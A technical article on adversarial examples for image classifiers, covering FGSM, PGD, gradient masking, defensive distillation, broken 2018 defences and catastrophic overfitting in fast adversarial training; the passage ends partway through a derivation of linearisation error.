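# Gradient masking and attacks scored on a linearised model

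## Attacks, robust accuracy and the three models in an evaluation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, bounded amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually an image. Each pixel changes too little for a person to notice, but a network that had recognised a cat now labels the picture "dog". The effect is large on networks trained in the ordinary way. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0% once an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

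Researchers have proposed many defences, but better attacks later broke most of those that looked strong at first. An attack can look weak for two reasons. First, most attacks find their changes by following the model's gradients, the derivatives of its output or loss with respect to each pixel, and those gradients may be useless. Second, the attack may work on one model while the evaluator counts its successes on another, such as a linear approximation of the network. In both cases, the evaluator gets a high robustness score for a model that may not be robust.

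### What an attack maximises

Let $x$ be an image with correct class $y$, and let $f$ be a classifier that gives each class a score. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. This constraint is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, since the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The changed image $x + \delta$ can be anywhere inside a small box centred on $x$.

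The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)$$

A positive margin means a correct classification and a negative one a mistake, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the margin drops below zero somewhere in the box. Attacks seldom work on the margin directly, though. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a constrained maximisation of the loss $L$, the same quantity that training pushes down:

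$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, a higher loss always means a smaller margin, but with more than two it may not. Suppose that at one point in the box the correct class has probability 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each. The loss is about 0.92, and the model is still right. At another point the correct class has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.54. The loss is only about 0.80, yet the model is wrong. Of these two points, an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first, even though only the second is misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that even the exact maximiser of such a stand-in loss may fail to be an adversarial example.

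### FGSM, and an early explanation of why it works

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the maximisation as if the loss were a straight line. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, evaluated at $x$. To first order,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each pixel contributes its own term, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$; if it is negative, $-\varepsilon$. Together these choices give

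$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$$

and the predicted gain in loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $g$. With $g = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and the predicted gain is 0.08. The whole attack costs one gradient computation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Others had guessed that the cause was extreme non-linearity. If a linear score $w^\top x$ has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ (not the margin here), changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$ the score moves by about 0.96, although no pixel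 value changes by more than about 0.03. With random signs the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017 for weights of equal size.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is linear up to a final squashing function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. With the same budget, FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% on a non-linear network for all ten digits. That success was their evidence for the theory, but it is indirect, because a step along the gradient can also raise the loss of a highly non-linear function. The direct test is to score the attack on a model that is linear in the input. Salvatore and colleagues (2026) list local linearity as one of several proposed explanations and propose a different one.

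### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the assumption that one gradient holds for the whole box. It takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)) \right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which for an L∞ budget clips each pixel back into its allowed range. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. For example, suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.500, the budget is 0.030 and the step size is 0.010. A random start puts the pixel at 0.515. If the gradient is positive for the first two steps, the pixel moves to 0.525 and then to 0.535, which the projection clips to 0.530. If the gradient then becomes negative, the next step moves the pixel back to 0.520. FGSM would instead take a single step from 0.500 to an edge of the range.

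The random start matters because the gradient at $x$ may not be representative of the box around it. Restarts repeat the attack from several random points, and the attack counts as successful if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network trained on adversarial examples. The network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

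More steps do not make up for a badly chosen step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations. They proposed a version of PGD that starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls. Over 43 defended models, their best conventional PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% when it maximised cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximised the negative of the margin. Their adaptive step size lowered the cross-entropy figure only to 54.00%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step rule.

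### Why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. What an evaluator would like to know is the accuracy under the worst attack the budget allows. (Some authors, Salvatore and colleagues among them, keep the term for that ideal quantity and treat the measured figure as an estimate.) The worst attack succeeds on every input where a given attack succeeds, and possibly on more. Hence

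$$\text{accuracy under the worst attack} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under attack } A$$

for every attack $A$ that respects the budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows the gap closing from above. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the budget stayed the same throughout. The search improved, and nothing in these figures indicates that 45.8% is the floor.

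*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes "an asymmetry" in which an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) develops this point for text classifiers, where the attack searches a finite list of paraphrases. A paraphrase that flips the prediction proves that the model is not robust, but a failed search rules out only the paraphrases on the list. Testing more inputs does not remove this limit. If a search finds nothing on 1,000 independent inputs, one can say with 95% confidence that the same search would succeed on at most about 0.3% of inputs, but a better search may succeed far more often.

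Croce and Hein combined four attacks into an ensemble, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one model, a version that used slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend that evaluators with several attacks combine them input by input. If one attack fools a model on three of ten images and another fools it on three different ones, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but combining them gives 40%. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) compares attack-based measures with proofs and explains that when a deterministic certificate holds for an input, no adversarial example exists within the budget around it. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only the specific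 inputs checked, and that in 2019 they were often computationally infeasible even for networks of modest size.

### Source, scoring and target models

Models play three roles in an evaluation. The source model is the one whose gradients the attack follows. The scoring model is the one on which the evaluator counts successes. The target model is the one somebody wants to make a claim about. We have so far used one model for all three roles, which is correct in an ordinary white-box test, where the attacker has full access. An attack is native if its source and scoring models are the same, and transferred if they differ.

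Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, measured an attack's success separately on the target and on the model used to make the examples, in an experiment on digit classifiers. The target was a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. They also trained a substitute, a separate network that imitated the target's answers, and attacked both with the same budget. Examples made on the substitute fooled it 93.55% of the time but fooled the target only 1.31% of the time, so using the substitute's figure for the target would overstate the attack's success by a factor of about seventy.

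| Gradients come from | Successes counted on | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | The target has an adversarial example | The target may be robust, or the search may have missed |
| Another model | Target | The target has an adversarial example | The target may be robust, or the change may not carry over |
| Target | Another model | Only the other model's mistake is certain | The target may still misclassify the input |
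| Another model | That same model | Only that model's mistake is certain | There is no evidence about the target |

The value of a success depends on which model scores it. An adversarial example counts against the target, wherever it came from, if it respects the budget and the target misclassifies it. This check is easy to get wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in the first version of their attack had let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. To fix this, they saved the finished examples to disk and had a separate script score them on the original defence and data.

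### Two ways to linearise a network

A linearised surrogate is a first-order Taylor approximation that stands in for a network. Since a network $f(x;\theta)$ depends on both its input $x$ and its weights $\theta$, "linearised" can mean linearised in the input or in the weights, and the two have very different consequences for an attack.

An input-linearised model expands the network around one data point $x_0$ and leaves the weights alone:

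$$\hat f(x) = f(x_0;\theta) + \nabla_x f(x_0;\theta)\,(x - x_0)$$

A tangent model expands it around one set of weights $\theta_0$, often the weights before training:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The tangent model depends on $x$ through the original network and the network's weight gradient, both of which are usually nonlinear in $x$. A toy network with one input and one weight, $f(x;w) = w^2x^2$, illustrates this. Around $x_0 = 1$, the input-linearised model is $w^2(2x - 1)$, which is linear in $x$. Around $w_0 = 1$, the tangent model is $x^2(2w - 1)$, which is linear in $w$ but quadratic in $x$. At $w = 1.5$ and $x = 2$, the network gives 9, the input-linearised model 6.75 and the tangent model 8.

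On an input-linearised model with two classes, one FGSM step finds the worst point in the box. On a tangent model it may not, and the attacker faces much the same optimisation problem as on any network. Tangent models come from the theory of very wide networks. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that a network trained by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate stays close to its tangent model, and that the gap shrinks as the layers widen. They noted that such networks are linear in the updates to their parameters "but not usually their inputs". The two meanings of "linearised" are easy to confuse. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they linearise the cost around the current value of the parameters, although the gradient in their formula is with respect to the input.

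### Gradient masking is a different failure

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. It may come from the design of a defence or from training.

Papernot and colleagues' experiment contains a probable case of gradient masking. When they trained the target with a smaller budget, 0.15, and attacked with 0.3, examples made with the target's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples made with the substitute's gradients fooled it 38.54% of the time. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one who has only a substitute. The substitute gave much better attack directions, so the problem was in the target's gradients.

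An attack computed on one model and scored on another can overstate robust accuracy even when the source model's gradients are sound. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step PGD attack against their CIFAR-10 network using gradients from three sources. Accuracy was 50.0% with the network's own gradients, 64.2% with those of an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with those of a copy trained only on clean images, compared with 87.3% on clean images. Networks trained only on clean images generally have usable gradients, and gradient attacks break them easily. Accuracy stayed high in the third case because the changes mostly did not transfer to the network being scored.

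Each of these problems has a different remedy. An evaluator who suspects masking should look for attack directions in a source other than the target's own gradients, such as an undefended version of the same network. An evaluator who has only a weak transferred attack should instead follow the target's gradients. If the evaluator counted successes on the wrong model, scoring the saved examples again on the target can be enough, and the attack may not need to change.

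## How defences make gradients useless

Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" in 2016. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't affect which image is nearest, so the output stays constant and its gradient is zero. The classifier still has decision boundaries, and adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of it often fool the original.

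Two years later Athalye and colleagues examined a batch of new defences and sorted the masking they found into three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A saturated softmax also masks gradients, even in a model with no defence.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered if it does not exist or is wrong, because some step of the model is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a very clean example. Put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, undefended network:

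$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With $c = 255$, this rounds each pixel up to the next of 255 levels, which hardly changes the image. But the function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule multiplies the network's input gradient by that zero. FGSM then moves each pixel by $\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(0) = 0$, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

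The network is as easy to fool as before. A pixel at 0.5 comes out of the staircase as 128/255. If an attacker adds 8/255 to the pixel, it comes out as 136/255, so the full change gets through. Goodfellow used this example to criticise CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at randomly sampled points and would rate this network as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous, but the derivative is still zero at nearly all sampled points.

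This kind of rounding is common because engineers store networks at low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) says the resulting masking gives a false sense of security, since an attacker can compute the change on a full-precision copy and apply it to the rounded network.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, discretises the input by replacing each pixel value with a row of $l$ bits, in which bit $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. Because ordinary gradient steps would not work on bits, they built their own attack for the encoded inputs, but it turned out to be weak.

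A gradient can also be computed correctly yet mislead. Athalye and colleagues found this in a method that detects adversarial examples from an input's distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours, measured inside the network. The gradient describes how the distances to the current neighbours change, but as the input moves, other images become the nearest and that gradient no longer applies. Attacks that included the detector's score in their loss produced images that either did not fool the classifier or were caught by the detector. Athalye and colleagues therefore ignored the detector and looked for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Within a perturbation budget of 0.015, this cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

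### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an image. The attacker then needs a change that works on average over the random draws $r$, which means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for a single draw. Suppose that for one pixel the gradient is $+3$ on half of the draws and $-1$ on the other half. The average is $+1$, so brightening the pixel raises the expected loss. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so it brightens the pixel on half of its iterations and darkens it on the other half, and the steps cancel on average. The attacker can prevent this by fixing one draw, but the resulting change is suited to that draw and may fail on the next.

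One of the 2018 defences resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position and pads it with zeros to a width of 331, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack optimised a single change to the image against a small, fixed set of these combinations, and they dismissed a larger version as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to its fixed set. An attacker can draw new random combinations at each step and get a good enough estimate of the average gradient without covering all of them.

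### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences clean the image before they classify it, and the cleaning is a long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move the image towards a more probable one nearby. Defense-GAN has a generator $G$ that turns a vector $z$ into an image. It searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of the input.

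To differentiate through such a search, an attacker has to unroll it, treating each step as another layer and multiplying the derivatives together. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it is left at the end. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Different directions shrink and grow at different rates, so a few come to dominate the gradient and small entries are lost to rounding error. Uniform shrinking or growth would not by itself stop FGSM or PGD, since both discard the gradient's size.

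The Defense-GAN paper tested an unrolled attack with no limit on the size of the change. The attack caused misclassification on 30% of images for the weakest version of the defence and on under 5% for the strongest. With that freedom, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so these low rates are better evidence of a weak attack than of a strong defence. Athalye and colleagues took them as a sign that unrolling had broken the gradients.

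### A saturated softmax

The scores that a classifier computes just before its output are called logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is nearly certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and all the terms are tiny. Now multiply all logits by a constant $\alpha$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model makes the same decision on every input. With two classes and an original margin $m$, the gradient becomes

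$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{\alpha m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

The numerator grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the denominator exponentially.

Suppose a model takes one pixel $x$ as input and has logits $6x$ and $4 - 6x$, where the first class is correct. The logits are equal at the decision boundary, $x = 1/3$. At $x = 0.5$ they are 3 and 1.

| Logits multiplied by | Logits at $x = 0.5$ | Probability of the wrong class | Loss gradient | Decision boundary |
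|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.12 | $-1.4$ | $x = 1/3$ |
| 10 | 30 and 10 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $-2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $x = 1/3$ |
| 100 | 300 and 100 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $-1.7 \times 10^{-84}$ | $x = 1/3$ |

With a budget of 0.2, FGSM on the first model moves the pixel from 0.5 to 0.3, which the model misclassifies. The third model also misclassifies 0.3, and in exact arithmetic FGSM would take the same step on it, because the gradient is still negative. But that gradient is too small for the usual 32-bit format, whose smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores it as zero. FGSM then leaves the pixel at 0.5, and the evaluator records a correct answer.

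Rounding damages the gradient well before all of it is lost. In the middle row the correct class has a probability of about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The factor $p_y - 1$ is then zero, while the rival's term is still nonzero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes this bug in standard implementations and offers a correction. The paper is about training, but an attack that calls the same code has the same problem. It can still use the gradient to raise a rival's score, but not to lower the correct class's score.

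Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects an attack on a defended CIFAR-10 model. With the model's original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss was enough to give a lower and much more reliable estimate of robust accuracy.

Saturation can also occur in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that the models classified correctly. For their ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000, while for a linear model it was never zero. They also worked through the arithmetic for two similar-looking marks. The gradient rounded to zero for the mark with logits of 49.2 and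 −48.6, but not for the one with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, where the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$. The networks probably became so confident because the task is easy.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to fail through saturation is defensive distillation, which Papernot and several of the same co-authors proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before taking the exponential. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets its temperature back to 1 when using it.

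The defence appeared to work well against the test attack, which changed a few pixels by a large amount to produce a particular wrong class. At temperature $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which the team interpreted as a loss of sensitivity to the input. They supported this with a derivation showing that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the derivatives of the output smaller. They expected the trained weights to preserve this smoothness after the temperature returned to 1.

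The weak point is the assumption of fixed logits. Training pushes the network towards confident answers, so if the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer scales them down. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. In effect, the defence had moved the model from the first row of the table above to the last.

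To repair the attack, they divided the logits by $T$ again, took gradients of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for picking pixels. The attack then reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security.

Also in July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. In their substitute-model experiments, however, Papernot and colleagues found that FGSM failed when they ran it directly on a distilled network but succeeded at every temperature they tried when they computed the changes on an undistilled substitute. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three new attacks that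 fooled distilled networks on 100% of images. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool each network.

Saturation does not explain every failure, because some versions of the few-pixel attack failed even though they work on the logits directly, so their gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the attack's selection rule, which treats all logit changes as equally important. The rule rejects a pixel that would raise the target class's logit by 10 if it would also raise the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted by 15. Larger logits make such rejections more frequent. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by $T$.

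*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks from training at high temperatures. The robustness may be real, but defensive distillation produced the same pattern without making models robust, so the result would need to hold up against attacks that correct for the scale of the logits.

### Nine defences from one conference

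By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences with iterative attacks like PGD, and several new defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined the papers that argued for white-box robustness at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine. One of the nine was the nearest-neighbour detector, which its inventors had not proposed as a defence. They attacked each within the limits set in its own paper, so a larger attack budget could not explain any success.

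Seven of the nine defences relied on making gradients useless. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives four before-and-after comparisons, all with a budget of 0.031. The resizing defence was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Kind of masking | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
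|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The second row is perhaps the most instructive, because it shows that thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained network worse. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training, was one of the two approaches in the study that did not obfuscate gradients. Mądry and colleagues' version, which used no encoding, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. The network with thermometer encoding had trained against its designers' weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

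Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. They first showed that its generator can produce adversarial images. A perfect search for the generated image closest to the input would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. This attack failed on the real system because the actual search is imperfect and often moves the image to somewhere harmless. A second attack, aimed at the imperfect search, reduced accuracy to 55%. Some of the remaining robustness therefore came from errors in the search.

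One of the 2018 study's six complete breaks later had to be redone with a new attack. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, keeping the most active ones with the highest probability, and the study reported 0% accuracy for it. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the study had attacked a faulty copy, which did not average its output over many random runs as the original defence does. To restore normal accuracy, the study had doubled the number of neurons it sampled, which weakened the defence. The old attack mostly failed against a correct copy, even with over 10,000 steps. Dhillon (the defence's first author) and Carlini then ran the defended network forwards but took gradients from the undefended one. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the study's count of six stands.

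### Obfuscated and masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for only some cases of what Papernot and colleagues called gradient masking. Gradients are obfuscated if the defence's design necessarily makes them useless, whether or not the designer intended this. A thermometer-encoded network has a zero derivative at its input whatever weights it learns, and random resizing makes the gradients random whatever classifier follows it. In the remaining cases of masking, the network learns weights whose gradients point the wrong way, and a different training run might not have produced such weights.

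The ballot classifiers fit the broader term better than the narrower one, because nothing in their design forces the gradient to zero. When Mahmood and colleagues trained the same ResNet-20 on a larger dataset that included ambiguous marks, the number of filled bubbles with a zero gradient at the first step fell from all 500 to 23.

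## How training can bend the loss surface

In the ballot classifiers, training alone had driven the gradients to zero. Adversarial training can also mask gradients if its attack takes only one step. Researchers use one-step attacks such as FGSM because running many steps of PGD on every batch of images makes training much slower. But a network can lower its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface so sharply near each image that the FGSM step lands where the loss is low.

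### A second solution to the training problem

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ at the worst point in each image's box:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\right]$$

One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the FGSM point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))\big)\right]$$

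The gradient in the second formula comes from the network being trained, so every change to the weights also changes the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough network can minimise the objective either by making the loss low throughout the box or by making it low at the FGSM point and much higher elsewhere. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum.

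This can happen in a model with one pixel and two classes. Let $t$ be the change to the pixel as a fraction of the budget, from −1 to 1, and suppose the margin is $0.5 - t$. FGSM moves to $t = 1$, where the margin is −0.5 and the model is wrong, so training raises the margin at that point. Training could change the margin to $0.5 - 0.2t$, which is positive for every allowed change. It could also produce the curved margin $0.5 - 4t + 4t^2$. FGSM still moves to $t = 1$, where this margin is 0.5, but at $t = 0.5$ it is −0.5, and PGD with steps of 0.25 finds a mistake on its first step. The curved margin nevertheless gives a lower training loss than the robust one, 0.47 against 0.55.

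Tramèr and colleagues looked for this solution in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a budget of 16/256. On average, this single step reached 19% of the loss reached by an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so the surface had not simply become flat.

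The error rates below show how much this affected the measured robustness. Every attack has the same total budget.

| Attack | Error of ordinary network | Error of adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, gradient of an ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
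| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The trained network seems almost immune to an attack that follows its gradient at the image. But if the attacker spends half the budget on a random step and computes the gradient from there, the error rate rises to 64.8%. This is higher than with two gradient steps, so for this network a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient. On a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, the attack with two gradient steps was slightly stronger.

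Adversarial training made the FGSM attack itself weaker. Changes computed on the adversarially trained network gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for changes computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had merely overfitted by learning to recognise FGSM changes, the changes computed on it should have fooled other networks as well as before.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other networks with fixed weights, so that the network in training could not weaken those examples. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. Iterative attacks on the network's own gradients worked about as well as before. Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained that way was over 90% accurate against the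 attack it had trained on, but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The change from one solution to the other can be sudden. A network in one-step training may become steadily more robust for many epochs (passes through the training data), then lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

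Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD. By the end of training, such networks classified about 85% of clean images correctly, so an evaluator who measured only clean and FGSM accuracy would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

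To measure how the surface changed, they defined gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\right]$$

A value of 1 means the gradient has the same direction throughout the box, and a value near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient nearby. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. It had been 0.85 at the random initial weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that, for very wide one-layer convolutional networks, alignment is at least 0.5 at initialisation. This high initial alignment helps to explain why one-step training works at first.

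Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with just one convolutional layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a tiny random change to the image switched many of the network's units on or off and changed the gradient completely. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no particular filters could be identified as the cause.

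In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show where the FGSM step lands after a collapse. They took a network trained with steps of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. As in the one-pixel example, a large step passes over the region where the network makes mistakes, while a smaller one lands in it.

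An attack with several steps can still miss the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a batch-by-batch record of a similar network in which accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model.

### Linearisation error and the length of the step

FGSM relies on a first-order prediction of the loss. The linearisation error is the gap between that prediction and the true value:

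$$g(\delta; x) = \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)\right|$$

In the one-pixel example, the bent model has a loss of 0.47 at the image. The gradient predicts a loss of 1.98 at $t = 1$, but the true loss there is also 0.47, so the linearisation error is 1.51.

For a smooth loss and a small change, the error comes mainly from the second-order term:

$$g(\delta; x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\delta^\top H \delta\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

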